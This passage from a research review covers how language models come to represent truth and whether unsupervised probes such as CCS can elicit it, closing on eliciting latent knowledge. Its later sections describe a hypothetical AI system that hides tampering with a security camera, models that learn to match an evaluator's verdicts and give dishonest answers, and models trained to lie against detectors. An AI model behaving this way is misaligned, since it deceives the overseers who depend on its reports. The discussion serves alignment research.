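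The best model Lin and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest was generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

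The example also shows that small models could score well by saying very little, because an answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where an empty reply was not an option. The choice of questions could also have skewed the comparison, because Lin and colleagues had discarded many that GPT-3 answered correctly. But a different family of models, which had played no part in the selection, showed the same trend. Larger models did better when the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so the wording probably did not cause the trend.

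The trend with size did not last. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up study in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size. It also points out that many of the questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve its score just by learning to say no. The original finding still shows that learning to predict text can teach a model to repeat popular falsehoods, but it doesn't show that better predictors always repeat more of them.

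### Training on contradictory answers

On TruthfulQA, nobody knows how often the training text contained each answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) controlled this frequency by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, while in the other the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its models are far smaller than commercial ones.

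Researchers usually test a model trained on both correct and incorrect solutions by checking whether it gives the correct answer more probability than one wrong answer. This can make a model seem to favour the truth when it doesn't. Suppose the error on a problem could take ten forms, and the model has learned only that half the solutions are wrong. It gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 and each of the ten errors a probability of 1/20. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any one error, although the errors together are just as probable as the correct answer.

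Krestnikov therefore listed every error that his program could have produced for a problem and added up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)].

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, however many forms the error can take. A share above 0.5 means the model gives the correct answer more probability than its frequency in the training text justifies.

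| Parameters | Correct answer beats the error in the text (random errors) | Share against all random errors | Share against a coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The usual test suggests a strong preference for truth at every model size, but by the summed share, only the largest model favours the correct answer over random errors, and only by nine percentage points. The small models give a lot of probability to answers absent from their training text, so their low shares don't show a preference for errors. In a related test with no wrong answers in the training text, the correct answer's share was still only 64.1% for the smallest model, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On a second set of problems, where correct solutions were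 not paired with wrong ones, the preference for truth appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over a coherent false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false answers were a little shorter, which makes them more probable. Among answers of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs and copies with consistent substitutions, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris. These models did not favour the original paragraphs either.

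The model also handled the two kinds of error differently when wrong answers outnumbered right ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a share of about 36%, well above its frequency of 20%. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the model favoured the false answer. It ranked that answer higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The clerk's date resembles a coherent error, because everyone who copied him repeated the same mistake.

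Random errors can be harmless in practice even when a model has no preference for truth. If different random errors share half of the probability, the correct answer is still the most likely single answer. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions by always choosing the most likely continuation, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with errors that followed a coherent rule.

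### Errors that the model can predict

Krestnikov originally thought the models favoured correct answers because those answers were easier to compress. In the first version of his paper, the main evidence came from giving each type of problem several false rules and choosing among them at random. The correct answer won 47% of comparisons with one false rule and 79% with two. He took this as a sign that having to store which rule applied put the false answers at a disadvantage. But when the probabilities of the false answers were added together, the correct answer's share hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only split the same false probability among more answers, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

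Another experiment varied how much the model had to store to learn a false rule. The rule added an offset from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to a product. If compression explained the model's preference for correct answers, longer tables should have strengthened it. At 86 million parameters, the model preferred the correct answer 55.6% of the time with one entry, and 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% of the time with 4, 16 and 64 entries. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for his experiments and doesn't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

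The first of those four figures is an exception to Krestnikov's main finding. A table with one entry is a single, consistent false rule, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, whereas the other coherent rules applied to a whole type of problem. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for the difference.

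His best evidence about what does matter comes from a further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The false answer again added one of ten offsets, but now the last digit of a number in the problem determined the offset, a pattern that a model could learn. The correct answer's share was 43–45%, compared with 55–57% when the errors were random. When the offset depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, the share was 48–49%. This suggests that an error loses probability when the model can't predict it from the problem.

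The low share does not mean that the models believed the false rule, because they may have just become less sure of the mathematics. The correct answer still had 64–72% of the probability when compared with only the false answer that the rule selected. At one model size, the averages suggest that about 43% of the probability went to the correct answer, about a quarter to the rule's answer and about a third to other errors. Krestnikov deleted the models' parameters after testing them, and the results he saved are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

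### Reliable and unreliable speakers

Krestnikov's texts did not indicate who had written each solution. Real text often does, and Joshi and colleagues argue that models use such clues. They use the word "persona" for the features shared by a group of sources that tend to be truthful, or tend not to be. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, have similar styles and agree on many facts. A model that has learned to treat them as one kind of source can predict that such sources will be right about a new subject, even if no single source is right about everything.

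Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a model already trained to follow instructions, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and then asked it others. The share of answers that human judges considered truthful rose from 32% to 58%, even though knowing that blood type doesn't determine personality, for example, doesn't help in deciding whether a cold day disproves global warming. Training on false answers lowered the share to 7%, and training on ordinary trivia also lowered it. Training on a quarter of the true answers worked as well as training on all of them, as one would expect if the model was learning which kind of speaker to imitate rather than learning new facts.

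However, the model may only have learned to answer "no" more often. On 83 misconception questions from another benchmark, truthful training raised the score from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 31%, so its effect carried over more clearly.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. When some speakers used mostly true meanings and others mostly false ones, the model could predict which meaning a speaker would use for an operator, even if the training data never showed that speaker using it. In another version, each speaker in the main training data was truthful about different operators. The model then predicted that a new speaker who had been truthful about three operators would be wrong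 about the fourth, because the most similar speaker in its training data had been wrong about it.

Linear probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of speaker came first in the equation, so fine-tuning may only need to change which answer the model gives.

This experiment supports the idea that models sort speakers into groups, but not that they can identify which group is right. In one set-up, two speakers used mostly true meanings and two used mostly false ones. If the researchers had called the second pair truthful, the equations would have been the same. Joshi and colleagues define text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in a field accept, so in 1543 the claim that the Earth stands still would have counted as truthful.

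### How a model could come to represent truth

In real text, style and subject alone might explain how language models learn to separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed both cues in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* to see whether a tendency for true statements to occur together would be enough to produce the separation. They call the claim that real text has this tendency the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

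Each passage in the artificial text contains two statements that link a subject to an attribute, such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Churchill's nationality is British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. Detecting whether the first statement is true therefore helps a model predict whether the second attribute will be correct.

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are very many possible attributes. A model that ignores the first statement gives the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8. In a true passage, this costs it log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits compared with a model that knows the passage is true. In a false passage, it has only 0.2 of the probability left for the random attributes, which costs it log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits compared with a model that knows the passage is false. Its average cost for not knowing is

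0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

Training to predict text can therefore reward a model for representing whether the first statement is true, even if nobody has labelled it. The reward is largest, at one bit per passage, when half the passages are true, and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are true.

Even with ρ at 0.99, a single-layer model learned to distinguish true statements from false ones. It first memorised the correct attributes, within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and confidently predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was false. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly detect from the model's activations whether the first statement was true. At about the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute when the first was false.

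In effect, the model compares the attribute it has stored for the subject with the attribute in the text. If they match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. The next step rescales every vector to the same length, so it enlarges what remains in a short vector, including the model's prediction for the second statement. The model is therefore more confident in that prediction after a true statement.

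Ravfogel and colleagues found the same sequence, first memorising and then separating true from false, in small multi-layer models trained on pairs of real factual statements. They also tested Llama-3-8B, which learned from ordinary text. The probability of the correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear probe trained on labelled statements distinguished true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Shifting the model's activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to make correct answers more likely, even after false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that Llama's representation arises the same way as their small model's.

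The evidence that falsehoods occur together in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a minister did not resign and an election did not take place would contain two "false" events but no false statements.

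In the artificial text, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with the subject. The model learns to recognise agreement with what it has memorised. If LatGPT developed such a representation from church texts, it would represent "the Earth stands still" as true. A probe trained without labels could find this representation and still give the wrong answer about the Earth.

### Falsehoods that no one wrote

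Models also produce falsehoods that were never in their training text. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and Vempala's theorem about facts that occur only once in the training text covers cases like this. In 2025, OpenAI researchers and Vempala derived a more general result by comparing the task of producing statements with the easier one of checking them.

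They imagine testing a model on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. A statement passes if the model gives it more probability than a fixed threshold, and the misclassification rate is the share of statements for which this gives the wrong verdict. They prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / invalid answers) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the threshold.

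Suppose a fifth of the birthday questions are about people who never appear in the training text. The model has to spread its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of them, so none of their true birthdays passes the test. These birthdays make up a fifth of the valid half of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Each person has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 invalid ones. A calibrated model must then produce falsehoods at a rate of at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or about 19.5%.

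Ordinary training makes δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. A system that answered from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text badly, because people rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

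Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and it does reduce common misconceptions. But many benchmarks grade only accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues criticise for rewarding guesses. Of ten widely used benchmarks that the 2025 paper examined, nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know".

In Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a model hallucinates when it departs from its source documents, whether or not what it says is true. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper that uses this framework, points out that a "fact" in it is anything the source documents could contain. By this definition, LatGPT would not be hallucinating if it repeated the Church's claim that the Earth stands still, but it would be if it said that the Earth moves and no church text said so.

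### Which falsehoods text can expose

Text can expose mistakes that people make independently. If many witnesses had dated the earthquake for themselves and some had made unrelated errors, the true date would probably still be the most common one. Text can also cast doubt on an unreliable source if the model can check some of that source's claims against more reliable ones.

A consistent falsehood is harder to expose, but it may conflict with other things that people write. The rule that a(b + c) equals ab + c gives 3(2 + 5) = 11, while anyone who adds first gets 3 × 7 = 21. A text with both calculations contradicts itself, and a model would have to learn when each applies. Krestnikov reports that the correct answer did better against a coherent rule in the pairwise test in a variant of his experiment that used chained verification, but he did not measure the summed share. Similarly, a theory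 about the planets has to fit every recorded position. LatGPT could use those records to choose between theories only if the records were precise enough that the theories did not fit them equally well.

The clerk's mistake about the earthquake may not conflict with anything else in the text, in which case a model can't find the right answer. A model also can't find a stranger's birthday if the text never mentions it, but it could recognise that it has no good evidence for any date and say so. A thousand documents agree about the earthquake, so the model would have to work out that they all copied one clerk before it could recognise that its evidence is weak.

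## Can training without labels pick out truth rather than something else?

A model that has worked out which claims are true also represents what the Church taught, what most people think and what a flat-Earth society would answer. A trainer without labels has to distinguish the truth from these, and checking for consistency helps only a little. Suppose she sorts claims into two groups so that every claim is in a different group from its denial. Sorting by truth meets this condition, but so does calling every true claim false and every false claim true. The same ambiguity lets models in peer prediction swap yes and no without penalty. Sorting by Church teaching also works if the Church took a side on every question.

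### Any property that splits the questions

CCS trains a probe so that its probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question add up to one, with the smaller close to zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can meet both conditions perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions.

Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property can be anything, such as containing an even number of letters. Define a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability of h(q) and the "No" text a probability of 1 − h(q). Its loss on each question is

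[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² + min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0.

The consistency term is zero because the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term is zero because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always zero. No probe can have a lower loss, so by this measure a probe for even numbers of letters is as good as a probe for truth.

For any probe with an imperfect loss, other probes have the same loss. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". Subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.2 and 0.9, which reverses the probe's answer. Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1, and each pair has one number that is 0.1 away from 0 or 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a version of the loss that treats certainty of truth and certainty of falsehood alike, so the two pairs have the same loss. This change can be made on any selection of questions, so for every CCS probe and any chosen set of answers, there is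 a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A CCS probe is usually built on a weighted sum of activations, and perhaps no weighted sum detects an even number of letters. What the probe finds in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant feature could mislead CCS. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of every unsupervised method they tested fell to chance at classifying the reviews. In many runs, CCS predicted the added word perfectly.

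In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. A probe trained on correct labels worked well, so the activations still contained the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the unsupervised methods could simply have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than finding a representation of her beliefs.

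That explanation fits another of their experiments less well. In the prompt, Alice sorted texts by topic and was right except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, but almost half of the CCS probes answered as she would have when the topic was a company, and did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic, and every method was accurate on a smaller model trained to follow instructions.

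Ordinary changes to a prompt's wording also affect the results. On TruthfulQA, telling Chinchilla to take each question literally and avoid common myths made the unsupervised methods more accurate. A trainer without labels would not know which wording had worked better.

### Are there only a few candidates?

Collin Burns, the first author of the paper that introduced CCS, had expected several features to behave like truth. He argued that there should be only a few, because it is useful for a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would call it true, but not very useful to represent what one particular celebrity would say on every question. The trainer could list the features that pass enough tests and then choose among them by hand. Burns guessed that one to three yes-or-no choices would remain, which means two to eight candidates. He thought even ten choices, or 1,024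 candidates, would probably not be much worse.

He also suggested choosing between features by testing them on questions that no human can answer. A feature for what people would say should stay near 50% on these, while a feature for what a very capable model believes should be far from 50%. This works only where people recognise their own ignorance. In 1543, a feature for what clergymen would say about the Earth's motion would also have been far from 50%. The trainer could look for questions that people admit they can't answer, but a feature for what astrologers would say might be far from 50% on those too.

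Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions. Each set of beliefs may be consistent enough to pass the tests. The experiments with Alice don't show whether the list is short, because the prompt supplied her opinion, and Burns was concerned with features that a model represents without such prompting. Neither side had counted the candidates. Even a short list would help only if it included truth, which it might not for a model like LatGPT.

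### Does a probe measure belief?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) fitted CCS probes to a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50–57%. Accuracy could not fall below 50%, because the tester keeps the better of the two readings of each probe. At one layer, the average probability was 0.99 for plain statements and 0.01 for negated ones. The probe had learned to recognise negation, even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activations to prevent this.

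Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe may turn information in the model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

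A CCS probe's output is also a poor guide to how strongly a model believes something, because the confidence loss pushes the probe towards confident answers even when the model is unsure.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

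- accuracy: it is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer;
- coherence: it respects logic and probability, and does not change when someone rephrases the claim;
- uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects;
- use: it guides what the model does.

They consider it an open, largely empirical question whether models have beliefs. Ravfogel and colleagues found that shifting Llama's activations made correct answers more likely, which is some evidence that the model uses the information those activations encode.

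How much these objections matter depends on what the probe is for. A trainer who wanted only accurate answers could use the reversed stock forecasts, as long as she knew that the uncle was always wrong. But someone trying to detect a model's lies needs to know what the model believes. According to *Did you lie*, an evaluation of lie detectors, every detector based on activations or on the model's output probabilities did much worse when researchers had trained the model to lie than when they had prompted it to.

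### Stress tests with Llama models

Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods that use no labels for the task at hand still work when the data resemble questions people can't check. They used Llama 3.1 base models, which judged each claim without reasoning first.

| Method | What it uses besides the model |
|---|---|
| Prompting without examples | Nothing |
| Prompting with randomly labelled examples | Unlabelled claims from the task |
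| Bootstrapped prompting | Unlabelled claims from the task |
| CCS probe | Unlabelled claims from the task |
| Principal-component probe | Unlabelled claims from the task |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels on comparisons of numbers |
| Combined probe | Unlabelled claims, plus the labelled comparisons |
| Ensembles of many probes | Unlabelled claims, plus the labelled comparisons in some versions |

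The principal-component probe uses the direction along which the paired activations differ most. The easy-to-hard probe learns from claims that one number is larger than another, in the hope that it will also work on harder subjects. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM, but in earlier work bootstrapped prompting had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. For comparison, they also tested random probes, as well as probes and prompts that used the correct labels for the task.

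#### Features more prominent than truth

For each school mathematics problem in GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model compared a correct solution with an incorrect one. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods became more than 10 percentage points less accurate. When the researchers instead altered the punctuation of one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its verbs to the past or future tense, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer reduced accuracy more because it was the most prominent of these features to the model.

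A further test used data in which the competing feature occurs naturally. The LIAR dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. In the version used for the test, the two labels were uncorrelated. The methods' answers followed political leaning when the prompt was about leaning. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, all the methods except ensembles of principal components still gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy.

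Online comments from the Civil Comments collection gave a similar result. The question in the prompt was whether a comment was sexually explicit, but for every method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. With the poems about the sun, ICM failed to find a preference that was not prominent in the model. Here, most methods found a prominent feature other than the one named in the prompt.

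#### Mostly correct or mostly incorrect examples

Someone who collects claims without knowing which are true can't make sure that half of them are true. This matters for CCS because it subtracts the average activations of all texts with the same ending.

Suppose that one component of the activations is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If half the claims are correct, the average for the texts ending in "True" is 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. If 99% of the claims are correct, the average is 0.98. Subtracting it leaves 0.02 for the correct claims and −1.98 for the incorrect ones, so the component is close to 0 for 99% of the claims. Its variance falls from 1 to 0.04, and a feature that was less prominent may now stand out more. If all the claims are correct, subtraction removes the component.

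As this reasoning predicts, CCS and the principal-component probe did significantly worse on GSM8K when every solution in the training set was correct. They should also have failed when every solution was wrong, but they did as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

The easy-to-hard probe avoids the problem because it never uses the task's own training set. Its advantage was clearest in a separate test on sequences of computer commands. Each method's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced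 set. The labelled comparisons of numbers were therefore useful for judging computer commands, but only with the larger model.

#### Questions with no definite answer

The third test mixed GSM8K solutions with political statements that express values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political statements scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

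relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores on the mathematics and X is an equal mixture of the scores on mathematics and politics. If the mathematical scores are all +1 or −1 and the political scores are all 0, the result is 100%. If the political scores are also split between +1 and −1, it is 50%.

Given a random correct mathematical solution and a random incorrect one, some methods would have scored the correct one higher more than 80% of the time. But no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. When the average scores on the two subjects are equal, a relative confidence below 60% means that the variance of the political scores was more than two thirds that of the mathematical scores.

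In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics instead of true answers from false ones. Bootstrapped prompting had marked every liberal answer as correct. Someone using such a method on open questions in ethics might mistake a consistent political outlook for the model's knowledge of the answers.

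### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. The first was to combine supervision on easy questions with consistency on hard ones. Consistency was meant to find the prominent features in the new subject, and the easy labels were meant to exclude the irrelevant ones. The combined probe is trained to minimise a weighted sum of its CCS loss on the unlabelled claims and its errors on the labelled comparisons.

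The other was to use an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, in case truth was a prominent feature but not the most prominent one. The researchers started from either random probes or principal components. In the unsupervised version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any probe whose answers differed from the current ensemble's on most claims. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out, but it doesn't make the ensemble track truth rather than another feature that many probes share.

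The other version gave more weight to probes that did better on the labelled comparisons. A probe that ranked true comparisons above false ones 90% of the time got about 55 times the weight of one that did no better than chance.

Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. For example, ensembles of principal components followed factual accuracy instead of political leaning on LIAR, but did not solve the similar problem with online comments. The study did not test methods that fine-tune the model, or consistency conditions stricter than those of CCS and bootstrapping, so it doesn't rule out a better method of either kind. The models also date from 2024, and a stronger model may represent truth more prominently.

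### Why earlier benchmarks hid the problem

In the benchmarks where these methods looked successful, correctness was usually the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair. A method that always finds the most prominent feature will then score as well as one that finds truth, so high accuracy can't show which kind of method it is.

There is evidence that CCS is the first kind. Farquhar and colleagues compared its answers with those from a method based on the main principal component, which doesn't use the consistency between a claim and its denial. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, which suggests that the consistency condition contributes little. Both methods use paired texts that differ only in the answer, and this pairing may account for most of their success.

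Standard benchmarks also hide the other two weaknesses, because their sets are balanced and their questions have definite answers. Researchers need known answers to measure accuracy, so they choose questions unlike the ones the methods were developed for. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures on real tasks could go unnoticed. A high score on school mathematics, for example, would be little evidence that a method could detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice.

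### Logical tests

We can test whether beliefs are logically coherent without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, it must be either even or odd, and coherent beliefs must reflect that. Tests with "and" and "or" would also detect a probe that reverses every answer, and probably one that counts letters.

However, tests of logical consistency leave many candidates. Suppose there are 20 claims with no logical connections between them, and any number of compound claims built from them, such as "A and B" or "A but not C". The truth or falsity of the 20 claims determines which compounds are true. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label the 20 claims true or false, and all of them pass every test.

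Connections between subjects reduce this number, but a complete description of another possible world would still pass, as would the beliefs of a person who never contradicted herself. Truth also may not be the most prominent candidate that passes, since it had no advantage over a coherent false rule in Krestnikov's models.

Logical tests don't require knowing which claims are true, but someone still has to specify which claims conflict. In ICM's test on TruthfulQA, the researchers used the correct labels to identify those conflicts.

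### Later events

Later events can help choose between candidate features that logic can't tell apart. Suppose two features remain, one for what people believe and one for what the model believes, and they give different predictions about some events. Each outcome then favours one of them. If the model's beliefs are right in 60% of these cases, then after 100 independent events they will have been right more often than people's beliefs about 97% of the time.

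Testing features against later events doesn't require anyone to know the answers in advance, but it does reintroduce a source of truth, which is available only after a delay and only for some questions. For questions that no event will settle, the trainer has to assume that the feature that predicted events well also tracks the truth. A feature that represents what expert forecasters would say might predict events equally well but be wrong on a question in philosophy.

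### A few trusted labels

Trusted labels provide a small but reliable source of truth. A single label is enough to tell a perfectly accurate feature from its exact reverse. If the feature is right only 70% of the time, one randomly chosen label will favor the feature over its reverse with probability 0.7, and the majority of 25 labels will do so with probability 0.98. If each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels would reduce Burns's 1,024 candidates to one.

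Labels can distinguish truth from an alternative only on questions where the two give different answers. A thousand labels about capital cities won't distinguish truth from common belief, because the two agree on those. A labelled set can easily miss a difference, as Levinstein and Herrmann found when they trained probes on correctly labelled statements, almost none of which contained a negation. The probes correctly classified 81–83% of scientific statements they hadn't trained on, but only 37–41% of negated ones. Adding negated statements about companies and the plain versions of the scientific statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%.

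A trainer who notices this gap can add more negations, but other gaps are harder to close. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties, such as "accepted by the scientific community", that may coincide with truth on any set of statements that people can label with confidence. To separate truth from expert opinion, the trainer needs questions that experts get wrong and she knows the answers to, and she will have few of these.

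So the labels have to come mainly from questions people can already answer, and their value for other questions depends on how well the training carries over. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, correct labels on comparisons of numbers helped the larger model recognise malicious commands, but did not stop the smaller model's probe from tracking political leaning when the prompt was a question about facts.

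## Does accuracy learned where answers can be checked carry over to where they cannot?

Suppose a company trains a model to judge whether computer programs are correct. An engineer labels several thousand short programs without error, but in longer programs she overlooks timing faults, such as one that makes a payment system charge a customer twice when two requests arrive at the same moment.

The model might learn to judge whether a program is correct, or it might learn to predict whether the engineer would call it correct. A model that predicts her verdict is an evaluation simulator. Both rules fit every label, and they differ only on programs that the engineer misjudges, where the company most needs help. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to show that even perfect labels do not determine which rule a model will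 learn.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name. It describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond by planning actions too complicated for people to follow. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a fake. To predict that video, the system must in some way have represented the tampering, but people watching the video could not see it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts when asked.

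The obvious method is to train the system on cases simple enough for people to know what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of model this training could produce. A direct translator reports what the system has worked out in terms people can understand. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer, so it is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person. As in the engineer's case, both fit correct labels equally well, but the human simulator fits mistaken labels better.

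More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on having more sensors than the system can fool. They look for a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. Their counterexamples therefore show how a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

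Friedl and colleagues turned the problem into mathematics. In the example, let Y be whether the program is correct, E the engineer's verdict and o what the model observes, which here is the program. The model earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. It therefore earns the most by giving the verdict that the engineer is most likely to give,

argmaxₑ P(E = e | o),

where "argmax" means the value with the highest probability. The honest answer is the one that the model considers most likely to be true,

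argmaxᵧ P(Y = y | o).

Friedl and colleagues call the evaluator's mistakes learnable if these two answers differ somewhere in training. Their Theorem 5.1 states that when the mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent, which can be a model that only answers questions, is robustly capable if it gives the highest-scoring answers even when conditions change. In almost all environments that meet some technical conditions, such an agent must also have an accurate model of the world, so its wrong answers come from dishonesty rather than ignorance.

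Suppose the training set had included programs with timing faults. The model assigns a 95% probability to one of them being incorrect, but it has learned that the engineer approves 90% of such programs. Answering "incorrect" gets an average reward of 0.1, and answering "correct" gets 0.9. Occasional random mistakes by the engineer, like a verifier's random errors, don't change which answer gets the highest average reward.

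The theorem describes a model that has learned everything useful about its evaluator. Training might end before a real model has learned her blind spots. The model might also learn a mixed rule, such as answering truthfully except about timing faults, which would match her verdicts in training without predicting her mistakes elsewhere.

Theorem 5.2 covers the original case, in which the engineer makes no mistakes during training. It has three conditions:

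- the reward matches the evaluator's best guess, and that guess is never mistaken under any of the conditions used in training;
- the evaluator makes mistakes under some other conditions;
- the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof shows that the objectives "give the true answer" and "match the evaluator" have the same best answers throughout training but different ones outside it.

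The theorem shows only that training may fail to produce an honest model, not how likely that is. It would hold even if training produced an honest model 99 times out of 100, as long as the developers couldn't rule out the other case. Most of the result follows from the indifference condition, because if training could produce any agent that scores perfectly, it could produce the simulator, which does. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues go further and claim that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. That requires every such strategy to meet the indifference condition, but two learning algorithms can favour different rules even when they receive the same feedback.

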